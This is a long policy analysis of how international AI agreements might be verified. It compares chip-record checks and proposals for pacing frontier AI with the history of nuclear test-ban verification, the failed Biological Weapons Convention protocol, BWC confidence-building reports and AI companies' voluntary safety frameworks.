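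In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned part of this into five principles for legislation. Chip records would help to check some of them much more than others:

| Proposal | What someone would have to check | What chip records could show |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally | That nothing started without one | When a large run began |
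| Mandatory outside testing | That the tested model is the one in use | Very little |
| Embedded evaluators | That the company hides no relevant work from them | Whether they know about every cluster |
| A waiting period before a much stronger model can help build the next | What people and AI agents use the new model for | That chips are busy, but not for what purpose |
| Limits on models whose safety lags behind their capability | What the model can do and how well its safeguards work | Very little |

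The waiting period is the hardest to check from outside. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the new model may still do safety and security work during those days. An inspector would therefore have to judge the purpose of a job, because the same model on the same chips might be testing a safeguard, improving its successor, or both.

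Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, which he calls the key to making any pacing commitment verifiable. They could read plans and talk to staff, which is impossible with chip logs alone. He cites bank supervisors as the precedent. START is a closer precedent for an international agreement, because its inspectors stayed around the clock at some of the other side's facilities. But those inspectors were sent by the other side. American evaluators at an American company might satisfy Washington, but Beijing would have little reason to trust their findings. For a global agreement, each country would have to admit the other's evaluators or find evaluators that both trusted.

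Anthropic has also postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. This should be easier to verify than a waiting period because it concerns a single large run, but it may achieve less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although Lifland suspects this is slightly too low. Lifland also estimates that repeating the 14-day wait for each new model would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the 60-to-90-day wait by about two months. These forecasts are uncertain and come from a group that wants a much longer slowdown.

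Lifland prefers to cap the compute that companies use for AI research. A cap would be easier to express as a number than a judgement about risk would be, but inspectors would still have to distinguish compute used for research from compute used to serve customers.

### Three inspections or seven

No verification scheme removes all doubt. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes the burden of proof as asymmetric when a state has to verify a negative claim. Finding one secret cluster proves a violation, but even a hundred clean inspections don't prove that none exists. Governments have to decide how much doubt to accept, as Washington and Moscow did in 1963 when they argued over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year.

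Seismologists could not settle the argument over how many inspections were enough. If sensors picked up 30 events a year that might be either earthquakes or small nuclear tests, and inspectors chose among them at random, a secret test would have a 10 per cent chance of a visit with three inspections and a 23 per cent chance with seven. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious events, but seismologists still could not determine which risk was acceptable. The American standard had also changed, since the United States had earlier asked for as many as 20 inspections.

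Daley draws on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to explain how each side of the test-ban debate used the remaining doubt about detecting secret tests. Setting off an explosion in a large underground cavity weakens its seismic signal. This trick, known as decoupling, was a real possibility, but it required suitable geology, digging a huge hole unnoticed and containing the blast. Opponents of a ban made the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and said that any remaining possibility of cheating was unacceptable. Supporters stressed how difficult the trick was and what would happen to a government that got caught. Both sides had technical arguments, but neither side's standard for acceptable risk followed from the science alone.

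Negotiators of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty dropped the idea of a yearly quota of inspections. Instead, a member state can request an inspection, which goes ahead if at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council approve. No state has been able to do this yet because the treaty has not entered into force, although the treaty's monitoring sensors already operate.

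A compute agreement would face the same argument over numbers. The parties would have to agree on whether inspectors must be able to find a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips or one of 10,000, how quickly, and with what probability. A senator or a Chinese general who disliked the agreement could always point to a smaller cluster that inspectors might miss. Relatedly, Panda and McKeon advise against worst-case thinking. They acknowledge that governments can't ignore catastrophic possibilities, but good verification can't start by assuming that every imaginable evasion will happen.

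### The Joint Verification Experiment

Shared measurements can sometimes narrow the disagreement. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States did not ratify it for years, partly because officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately from abroad. Explosions of the same size produced a stronger distant signal from the Soviet site in Kazakhstan than from Nevada, because the rock beneath the two sites differed. Analysts who applied the Nevada scale therefore overestimated the size of Soviet tests, and the Reagan administration accused Moscow of probable violations.

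In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union ran the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists helped measure an American nuclear explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists helped measure a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. The Americans favoured putting a cable in a hole near the bomb and measuring how fast the shock wave crushed it to estimate the size of the blast. The Soviet side preferred seismic measurements. The experiment let them compare both methods on the same explosions. In 1990 they signed a new verification protocol that used both, and the treaty came into force that December.

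The experiment took place after relations had improved, so it doesn't show that technical work can produce a political opening. Daley's example of the Group of Scientific Experts is better evidence that technical work can at least come before one. Scientists from many countries spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the 1996 treaty's monitoring system. But they worked within an established arms-control process, and Daley doubts that there is that much time for AI.

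### When access reveals secrets

Better measurement does not help if a government won't let anyone measure. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare mainly because the access a state needs to judge whether its rival is complying can also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access is enough for the inspector and safe for the inspected state, and in many rivalries no such level exists. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2022) likewise calls arms control the exception, and notes that states need it most and trust one another least when competition is intense.

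Satellites make the problem easier because they can observe a country without its permission. According to Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whether they work for a given technology depends on how easily an observer can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. If the uses look alike, inspectors need closer access to detect a violation, and that access exposes more that is unrelated to the treaty when the technology is deeply integrated.

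Daley places frontier compute between missile silos and fermenters in how easy it is to verify. Silos are large, fixed and distinctive, so satellites can count them. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it is full of commercial secrets. A large training cluster is visible, but it can serve scientists, paying customers, intelligence agencies and the army, and these uses may look similar from outside.

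To confirm the size of one training run, an inspector might ask how many chips the site has, how the operator has connected them and how busy they are. The answers could also reveal how fast the country could mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks lie. Daley suggests that even routine summary reports might, over time, reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, especially if an analyst combined them with satellite images and job advertisements. A rival could also store the reports and study them years later with better AI.

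Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy: the monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Cryptographic techniques can already prove a result without showing the data behind it, and Lawfare presents them as a great improvement on human inspectors who have to look at secrets. Recent work has measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but Daley is more cautious than Lawfare and regards it as conjecture that a whole compute agreement could withstand a hostile state.

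### Could AI become as verifiable as nuclear weapons?

Baker's study is more hopeful. It examines nuclear safeguards, American-Russian missile treaties and nuclear test bans, and finds no known major failure of the strongest verification system in each area. These systems detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Weaker earlier systems did fail, most notably the safeguards that missed undeclared facilities. The record is encouraging, but it would not include a violation that was never detected.

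Baker concludes from this that checks on large-scale AI training could become about as manageable as nuclear checks were, under two conditions. Engineers would have to find affordable, tamper-resistant ways to inspect AI chips without exposing secrets. Governments would also have to set up a limited system early, with enough legal authority to expand it quickly when they want to. All the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range missiles, where more was at stake.

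Baker acknowledges that governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but notes that nearly all of them have disclosed their nuclear energy facilities and that the two superpowers even disclosed their nuclear weapon bases. Rough calculations put the direct cost of inspecting AI data centres below or near what states already accept for nuclear safeguards. That estimate covers only compute-intensive work in data centres and assumes that consumer chips can't be used to evade the rules. In 2023, Baker thought states would accept less expense for AI because they gave its security a fairly low priority, though this could change.

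Daley's main argument is that these objections can't be dealt with one at a time. A government that fears spying restricts the inspectors' access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents in the other country use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, which requires more intrusive inspections and revives the fear of spying. Better technology can make this worse. If AI helps inspectors detect a hidden run, it also helps them extract secrets from the same data, so the inspected government may give them less data.

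Baker calls a difficulty manageable if at least one nuclear system faced something as hard and still succeeded. But the examples for secrecy, cost and lack of precedent could come from different nuclear systems, so it doesn't follow that one AI agreement could cope with all three together. Baker's first condition also doesn't avoid Daley's objection, because it depends on an inspection method that protects secrets against a hostile state, and Daley doubts anyone has yet shown that such a method works.

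The historical record doesn't entirely support Daley, either. The cycle of doubt and secrecy helped to keep underground tests out of the 1963 treaty, but the superpowers broke it in the late 1980s by letting inspectors live beside missile factories and bringing instruments to each other's test sites. Daley accepts that good design can slow the cycle. Baker's conclusion about what preparation might achieve for large training runs therefore seems reasonable. It covers much less of the problem when companies gain capability through longer reasoning, or when the rule concerns what an AI system may be used for.

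Verification may take longer to prepare than Amodei's plan allows. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that a scalable verification system may take a few years of intense effort. Panda and McKeon urge researchers to do the technical work now, even if an agreement looks unlikely, and propose an exchange between verification experts. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for AI incidents, which would let them talk but not carry out inspections.

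Chinese and Western researchers have already done some of the groundwork together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) aims to turn broad safety goals into claims that someone could check. It considers human oversight, technical proofs and monitoring of infrastructure, and finds that the methods vary in maturity. Daley wants laboratories, chip makers and government agencies to begin with short tests, perhaps held unofficially or in parallel within each country. One test could follow the pattern of 1988, with each country training a model on an agreed amount of compute while the other's experts estimate that amount from logs and power readings. A separate team would try to find out what else the readings revealed.

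## The failed verification protocol for biological weapons

Daley wants governments to test AI verification before they negotiate over it. With biological weapons, governments agreed on a ban first, in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), and did not seriously try to write rules for checking compliance until the 1990s. The BWC lets members keep microbes and toxins for peaceful purposes but not for hostile ones, so the legality of a laboratory's work can depend on what its owner intends.

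### From VEREX to the composite text

At the treaty's 1991 review conference, some governments wanted to start negotiating verification rules. The United States blocked negotiations, arguing that no international body could verify the ban. It agreed only to a study, known as VEREX, in which government scientists examined possible verification measures in 1992 and 1993. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, calls the results vague and inconclusive, and thinks the study mainly kept verification under discussion until American policy changed. Ward was deputy head of the US delegation to the talks that followed.

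American policy changed under President Clinton. His officials also doubted that anyone could fully verify the BWC, but they thought a supplementary agreement, or protocol, could still deter cheating by making biological work more open. In September 1994 a special conference in Geneva created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate one.

The group's mandate covered four subjects because governments wanted different things. Western countries wanted measures to promote compliance. Russia insisted on "definitions of terms and objective criteria". The Non-Aligned Movement, made up mostly of developing countries, insisted on measures to carry out Article X, the treaty's promise of peaceful scientific exchange. The fourth subject was the confidence-building measures, the yearly reports that members had already agreed to submit. Every decision required consensus.

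Talks began in 1995, and about 55 states took part. From 1997 they worked on a "rolling text", a draft in which square brackets marked disputed wording. It grew to 343 pages and was still full of brackets. On 30 March 2001 the chairman, Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, offered a 218-page "composite text" with compromises of his own. Chairmen had used the same technique to finish the CWC and the nuclear test-ban treaty.

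### How the protocol would have worked

Each year, members would have declared their biodefence work, high-containment laboratories, work with listed agents and toxins, and larger microbial production plants. Edward Lacey, a State Department verification official, described these categories at a congressional hearing in July 2001, published as the House Committee on Government Reform's *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols* (2002). He said the categories had to be selective because a list of every site that could make a weapon would include breweries and yoghurt makers.

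Staff of a new international organisation would then have visited randomly chosen declared sites. During these "transparency visits", the people running the site could have decided what the visitors saw. If a declaration was unclear or seemed incomplete, the organisation could have asked about it in writing, then held a meeting, and finally made a clarification visit.

A member with serious suspicions could request a challenge investigation. This would be either a facility investigation of a particular site or a field investigation of an alleged attack, an accidental release or a suspicious outbreak of disease. The inspected country would have a right to managed access, which would let it refuse a request if it found another way to answer the inspectors' question.

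Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, compared these arrangements with what the BWC offered by itself:

| Situation | BWC alone | BWC with the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Routine information | Voluntary reports of uneven quality | Mandatory declarations |
| Checks on that information | None | Random transparency visits |
| Unclear or missing declarations | No procedure | Written questions, a meeting, then a visit |
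| Suspected breach | Consultation or a complaint to the Security Council | Consultation, then an investigation |
| Suspected attack | UN investigation if the country concerned invites it | Field investigation |

*Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), an editorial in the *CBW Conventions Bulletin*, explains that the protocol was meant to make a government less certain that it could hide a secret weapons programme. Its supporters did not expect inspectors to find every such programme. Illegal work at a declared plant would risk a random visit. Moving it to an undeclared plant would avoid such visits, but a defector or an intelligence report could then lead to an investigation of a site the government should have declared.

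James Leonard, a former US disarmament ambassador, made a similar case at the congressional hearing. He accepted that the protocol could not detect cheating with high confidence and thought the draft should have been more intrusive. But he argued that potential violators tend to overestimate what the United States can discover, so even a weak protocol would frighten them more than a treaty with no checks.

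### Washington's reasons and the reply

The Ad Hoc Group's last scheduled session opened on 23 July 2001. Within two days, about fifty states had endorsed the composite text as the basis for a final agreement. On 25 July the head of the US delegation, Ambassador Donald Mahley, said the United States could not support the text "even with changes". According to the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), the draft "will not improve our ability to verify BWC compliance" and would put "national security and confidential business information at risk".

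Mahley first argued that the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and that the list kept changing. The protocol would cover a nearly random selection of them, and inspectors would visit a random selection of those, which Mahley called "twice-removed randomness". Most visits would also take place in countries with large biotechnology industries, and those countries were the least likely to be making weapons.

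Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant sites, declares 50 of them and receives random visits to five of the declared sites each year. A secret programme at a declared site has a 10 per cent chance of being visited in a given year, and a 65 per cent chance of being visited at least once in ten years. If the programme is equally likely to be at any of the 10,000 sites, its yearly chance of being visited falls to 1 in 2,000. A visit might also reveal nothing. Lacey told Congress that a violator could easily clean up or conceal the evidence, and that the equipment for a militarily significant programme could fit in a small, unremarkable space.

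Mahley said that more intrusive inspections would not solve this. American officials had considered the most extensive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those would not provide useful, accurate or complete information.

Inspections could also expose business secrets. A drug plant's capacity could reveal the size of its market and its likely profits, and the arrangement of its equipment could show why it was more efficient than a competitor's. A company could limit what inspectors saw, but they might still infer a secret from what remained visible. Limiting access might also look suspicious, and a rival could use that to spread false accusations.

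Biodefence presented a similar dilemma. The United States had the largest programme that any negotiator had described. Declaring it in full might expose its weaknesses, but exemptions would give other countries places to hide illegal work. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the administration's review found 37 problems with the draft.

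Pearson and his two co-authors, all academics at British universities, thought Washington should have asked whether the protocol would give more information than the BWC alone, rather than whether the information would be complete. They also disputed how many declarations the protocol would require. The negotiators had tried to cover only the most relevant facilities, and national surveys suggested 30 to 50 declarations for Canada, about 40 for Italy and 50 for the five Nordic countries together. Companies would not have to include confidential commercial information in their declarations.

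Pearson and colleagues found the American position inconsistent as well. In 1994 the United States had itself proposed a mandatory system with short-notice, on-site measures. It had since submitted only about 16 of the group's more than 450 working papers, compared with 44 from Britain and 78 from South Africa. It had also successfully asked that countries declare fewer biodefence and production facilities, and then complained that the declarations would be incomplete.

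This rebuttal is strong on what the protocol would have added but weaker on undeclared sites. A short list of important laboratories would do little against a violator who could work in a single room elsewhere. It would help more against a large programme that needed high-containment laboratories or industrial fermenters, because a government would struggle to explain why it had not declared them. The two sides were partly arguing about programmes of different sizes.

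Neither side had much practical evidence from American industry on whether inspections would endanger business secrets. Mahley told Congress that the government had run no official trial inspections at US pharmaceutical companies. The companies were wary because the government would have had to share the results of a trial at one firm with that firm's competitors. After the rejection, the *CBW Conventions Bulletin* urged governments to begin voluntary trials at industrial and biodefence sites.

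### The end of the talks

The other negotiators could in principle have finished the protocol without the United States, but Rissanen (2001) reports in *A Turning Point to Nowhere?* that they had decided against it by the end of the session's second week. The United States had the world's largest biotechnology industry, so many diplomats thought an agreement without it would be meaningless. They also expected that China and Russia would then stay out, leaving only the protocol's supporters to inspect one another. The group turned to writing a report on its work, but could not agree on whether to blame Washington, and ended the session on 18 August without a report.

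The BWC's review conference opened in November, two months after the 11 September attacks and soon after the anthrax letters in the United States. John Bolton, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused six countries of running secret biological weapons programmes. He said the protocol would have given such countries a "safe harbor" and everyone else a false sense of security. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2002), in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, replied that violators would probably not have joined, because the protocol would have made exposure more likely. Their reply answers Bolton but gives some support to Mahley's complaint that inspectors would spend their time in innocent countries. The protocol might have affected violators mainly by making their refusal to join conspicuous.

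On 7 December, less than two hours before the conference was due to end, the United States proposed abolishing the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. *Left in Limbo* (Rissanen 2002) describes the anger of America's closest allies, who had received no warning. The 91 states present avoided outright failure by suspending the conference for almost a year. The mandate remained legally in force, but the negotiations were over.

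### Whether the talks could have succeeded

Many people blamed the United States for the failure. Ward thinks it was inevitable from 1994, because the mandate gave governments that wanted to weaken the BWC a place in the talks.

Russia was Ward's main example. It had inherited the Soviet weapons programme, and American officials suspected that part of it continued. In 1995 Russia proposed definitions for more than a dozen terms, including "biological weapon" and "hostile purposes". A Canadian delegate asked sarcastically whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty because it did not know what the words meant. Russia also wanted threshold quantities of pathogens, below which a facility would be presumed innocent. Ward argues that this would have protected illegal work, since the BWC bans any quantity that has no peaceful justification. Russia also tried to exclude evidence from defectors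 and opposed investigations of suspicious outbreaks.

Iran, India, Pakistan and China led a different campaign against export controls. They wanted to end the Australia Group, in which like-minded countries coordinate their controls, and to let a panel of experts overrule a country that refused to sell biological equipment. A government defending a refusal before the panel might have had to reveal its intelligence sources. Pakistan also wanted a right to refuse challenge investigations on national security grounds.

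Western governments did not offer a strong alternative. The European Union wanted a protocol modelled on the CWC, with broad declarations and a large inspectorate, but many American officials wanted something much smaller. Factions in Washington fought over this from 1995 to 2000. In May 2001, China, Pakistan, Iran and others called for a return to the bracketed rolling text, which Ward takes as proof that Tóth's compromise had already failed.

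Ward had represented one side in the talks, but supports much of this account with working papers that the delegations submitted. The account shows that agreement was far from assured, but Ward draws a stronger conclusion. Rissanen reports that by July, Iran and Cuba were ready to negotiate on the composite text and India thought it could accommodate the remaining disagreements. Some diplomats suspected that governments were making gestures that committed them to little, because they knew the Americans were about to reject the draft. That suspicion was never tested, because the Americans did reject it. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in Clinton's White House, said that his administration would have embraced the protocol. The CWC and test-ban talks had also gone through difficult final bargaining, although Ward considers the dissatisfaction in 2001 much worse.

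### How far AI resembles biology

Dual use did not by itself cause the BWC protocol to fail, although fermenters, like data centres, can be used for harmless or dangerous work. Leonard pointed out that the CWC and the NPT also depend partly on intent, and that inspectors verify compliance with both reasonably well.

Biological weapons programmes were harder to verify than chemical ones because they lacked outward signs. Lacey told Congress that a militarily significant chemical programme needed many tons of agent, whereas a biological one needed only pounds. By contrast, frontier AI models are trained on conspicuous clusters that only a few companies can assemble. A register of the largest AI sites could therefore be far more complete than any list of biological laboratories, and Mahley's objection about randomness would be much weaker.

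After training, AI again resembles biological weapons in being hard to verify, because a copied model can run on far less hardware than it took to train, and inspectors who find it running may not learn what its users intend. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would face both problems, since the forbidden act would depend on intent and could take place in an ordinary laboratory with ordinary computers. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) describes calls for such an agreement as "disconnected from reality".

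Commercial secrecy poses much the same problem for AI, since inspectors can learn as much about an AI company from its chip logs as they can about a drug maker from its production capacity. Cryptography might protect the AI company's secrets, an option BWC negotiators did not have for fermenters. AI executives also now ask for outside evaluators, though not necessarily foreign ones, while American drug companies were reluctant to host even a trial inspection.

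Both sciences also change quickly, so the BWC talks offer a lesson for compute thresholds. A violator would have known from Russia's proposed threshold quantities how much it could keep without attracting suspicion. A developer can learn much the same thing from a rule that covers only training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and runs below that line will produce more capable models as training methods improve. One remedy is to separate the trigger for a declaration from the limit of what is allowed. Western negotiators wanted the protocol's list of agents to work this way. A laboratory that handled a listed microbe would have to declare it, but a weapon made from an unlisted microbe would still be illegal.

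That remedy requires an underlying ban, and AI has no such ban. When the protocol failed, biological weapons remained illegal under the BWC. If talks on an AI agreement failed in the same way, only national laws and companies' promises would remain.

The United States could end the biological talks because other countries saw little point in continuing without its industry. It has at least as much influence over AI, and President Trump has already rejected global control of the technology. China's position in AI makes the comparison less exact. Either country could still end a bilateral agreement on its own, but the two would not need the consent of fifty others. They might therefore avoid the mixture of trade, development and security demands that Ward blames for the failure in Geneva.

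### Trump's proposal for AI verification

The United States unexpectedly returned to BWC verification on 23 September 2025, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant". Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, and the White House published no plan.

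Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, judged that AI would not solve the verification problem. He still thought the speech valuable because it came from a country that had resisted verification for decades. He argued that diplomats should stop analysing the technical details and try to turn Trump's interest into lasting support. They might, for example, offer the United States a chance to export its AI tools to poorer members for biomedical research and treaty reporting. In early December, he warned that the opportunity was already fading because Washington had taken no further action.

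Officials finally explained the proposal in Geneva on 15 December, at a lunchtime side event at the annual BWC meeting. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said AI could help governments compile their yearly reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect and trace an attack, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification again at the end, calling for "new thinking", but did not connect it with AI.

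Jean Pascal Zanders, a specialist in chemical and biological disarmament who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, notes in The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* that the United States submitted no working paper and that the speakers avoided questions about how to establish that an AI verification system worked. The other American speakers hardly mentioned verification either. Zanders concludes that Trump never had a concrete system in mind. He thinks the event mostly presented basic information about AI, with weak links to the treaty.

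Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* describes a modest system in which software could compare treaty reports with scientific papers, patents, budgets and purchases, then flag changes for a human analyst. For instance, a laboratory that suddenly stopped publishing might warrant a question. The article suggests a voluntary one-year trial that would use only information available without site visits and would let governments respond before anyone drew conclusions.

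Such a system could help with Mahley's problem of having too many facilities to watch. It would help less with judging intent, which Lacey thought usually required information from people with direct knowledge of a programme. Of the 113 members that submitted reports in the year covered by the treaty's 2025 annual report, 74 restricted access to them, so software trained on the public reports would mostly scrutinise the governments that had been open. Georgetown Security Studies Review adds that AI cannot create a verification system that the members have not agreed to.

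The members of the Biological Weapons Convention still have not agreed to a verification protocol. Talks on strengthening the treaty continued through 2026, but when CBW Events, which reports on the treaty's meetings, covered the working group's ninth session, the only working paper so far had come from Iran and concerned attacks on peaceful biological facilities. On 7 December 2026, António Guterres told the group that AI was making biological weapons easier to develop and that the treaty still provided no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

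## Voluntary reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention and by AI developers

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) never adopted a verification protocol, so they rely heavily on confidence-building measures (CBMs), yearly reports that each member should send to the United Nations. AI companies have also promised to publish reports on how they manage dangerous models, at first with no legal duty to do so. CBMs are the closest treaty precedent for this voluntary reporting and have almost forty years of results.

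### What members report

The treaty's 1986 review conference created confidence-building measures (CBMs) "to prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) lists the four original subjects: high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease, the publication of research, and contacts between scientists. Experts from 39 countries worked out the details in 1987. They set 15 April as the deadline for reporting on the previous calendar year, and that deadline still applies.

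The 1991 review conference made the largest changes. It added biodefence programmes, national laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories, and let governments tick a box if they had nothing to declare. In 2011 members simplified the forms and dropped the one on contacts between scientists. They now fill in six:

| Form | Subject |
|---|---|
| A | Research centres, laboratories and biodefence programmes |
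| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease |
| C | Publication and use of research |
| E | Laws and regulations |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes |
| G | Vaccine factories |

The treaty does not mention CBMs. They come from consensus decisions at review conferences, and the 1986 conference described them as "politically binding". A government that fails to report therefore breaks no law, but it does neglect something the members agreed to do. Some governments consider reporting an obligation, while others see it as entirely voluntary. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025) records that delegates repeated both positions at talks in August 2025, and that several wanted to settle the matter by making reports mandatory. CBW Events reports that a year later delegates still could not agree on how to handle proposals for changing the forms.

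### Participation since 1987

Participation was low for decades and has since risen. This table gives the number of reports and the approximate share of members that sent one:

| Year | Reports | Share of members |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 17 | 16% |
| 2003 | 35 | 23% |
| 2011 | 69 | 42% |
| 2016 | 83 | 47% |
| 2021 | 92 | 50% |
| 2023 | 106 | 57% |
| 2024 | 113 | 60% |
| 2025, to 12 September | 108 | 57% |

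The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). The incomplete 2025 figure comes from a background paper on the treaty by the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025), which expected the final total to exceed the 2024 record.

Practical help accounts for part of the recent rise in reporting. Daniel Feakes, who heads the support unit, told an August 2025 meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), that the unit had held 55 training events since 2022 for people from 145 member states. The number of members that had never reported fell from 62 in 2020 to 35, and the number reporting on time rose from 39 to 67.

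The first report takes the most work because officials have to find out which ministries and laboratories hold the information. In later years they can update the previous report. Of the 128 members that had sent a first report by 2020, 88 reported in at least half of the following years. At the August talks, Bhutan's delegation said that small states mostly lacked resources rather than political will. A lack of resources would explain why training has helped, but not why some wealthier governments reported irregularly.

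### What the count leaves out

Between May 2023 and January 2024, Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 people from 24 countries (38 who worked with national delegations and 15 independent experts) to find out what the reports achieve. They sorted the answers by theme and concluded, in *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024), that CBMs have made no meaningful difference to confidence that members are obeying the treaty.

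The study is a good guide to what experienced practitioners think, but the team did not audit the reports themselves. The team chose people for their expertise and invited more than 160 individuals and offices, so those who accepted may care more about CBMs than the average official does. Still, the interviews and the support unit's figures show four separate failures, and the yearly count measures only one of them, the failure to report.

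About 40 per cent of the convention's members submitted no report even in 2024, when a record number did. Only 63 members, a third of the membership, reported every year from 2020 to 2025. North Korea had reported only once by 2021.

A nearly empty report adds as much to the total number of reports as a thorough one. Japan has promoted a step-by-step approach, in which a government starts with whichever forms it can manage and adds the others in later years. This brings in new participants, but the number of reports can rise faster than the amount of information in them.

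Many omissions are innocent. Officials interpret "biodefence" differently, translators choose different words, and an overworked ministry may not know about every laboratory. Shearer and colleagues' interviewees worried more about governments that leave things out on purpose. For example, Russia is one of nine countries that reported every year from 1987 to 2021, but the first of those reports came from the Soviet Union while it was still running its secret weapons programme.

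The forms can miss important work even when governments fill them in honestly. Much research on dangerous microbes happens outside the highest-security laboratories, and modern methods need less space and fewer people. Anyone can also find scientific papers and news of outbreaks online long before the yearly report arrives.

Each government decides whether the public may read its report under the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2023 only 31 of 104 reports were public. By August 2025 the public share was 35 per cent, or about 36 reports from the convention's 189 members. Some of the secrecy may be accidental, since interviewees suspected that certain governments had restricted access years ago and never reconsidered. Several also pointed out that governments publish similar or more sensitive information under other international agreements.

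Members can read one another's restricted reports, but few do so regularly. The support unit polled about 60 of the national officials who prepare CBMs. It found that 7 per cent regularly looked at other countries' reports, 34 per cent sometimes did, 30 per cent hardly ever did, and 29 per cent never did. The poll was small and informal, but these officials are the people one would most expect to be interested.

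The unit has four posts and no mandate to analyse what members write. It can count reports and help people file them. For years it had no money to translate them, and one interviewee recalled an estimate that translation would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half the treaty's annual budget. The reporting website, relaunched in 2024, now offers machine translation. But a government that finds a gap in another's report still has no routine way to ask about it. It can request a formal consultation, but that might look like an accusation.

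These failures reinforce one another, because officials have less reason to write good reports if nobody reads them, and people have less reason to read thin ones. Asking for more detail would add to the work and might reduce the number of reports. There is also some fear that the information could be misused. Russia wants members to declare their military biological work in other countries. Several interviewees thought this proposal was politically motivated, and one was concerned that the information would feed disinformation.

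The defenders of CBMs have a point. Many delegations told Shearer and colleagues that preparing a report had taught them what their own laboratories and ministries were doing. Poorer countries use the reports to look for partners and assistance. Feakes also reminded members that CBMs were never meant to test compliance, so it would be unfair to criticise them for failing to detect violations. A fairer criticism is that they have done little to reduce suspicion, which was their purpose.

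### Voluntary reports on AI

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A framework should explain which risks the company considers intolerable, how it will test for them, and what it will do if a model comes too close to posing them. Companies may withhold details if publishing them would increase the danger or reveal sensitive business information.

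By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. That is 60 per cent, the same share as for BWC reports in 2024. The 12 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, which makes the AI figure better than it looks. But the figure covers only companies that chose to sign, so it is not lowered by the lack of a framework from China's DeepSeek, which did not.

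Here too, publication is little evidence of quality. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The best framework scored 35 per cent and the worst 8 per cent. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on each criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. The scores are low partly because the criteria are strict, since companies had promised to produce a framework but not to meet these particular standards.

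The G7's Hiroshima Process, which began in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, opened a reporting scheme for the code. Organisations fill in a questionnaire on subjects such as risk assessment, security and governance, and the OECD puts the answers online. Twenty took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but some of the others do not build frontier models, so the total is a poor measure of how much frontier AI the scheme covers. The OECD published an analysis of the answers but did not check whether they were true. The BWC's support unit has no mandate to publish such an analysis.

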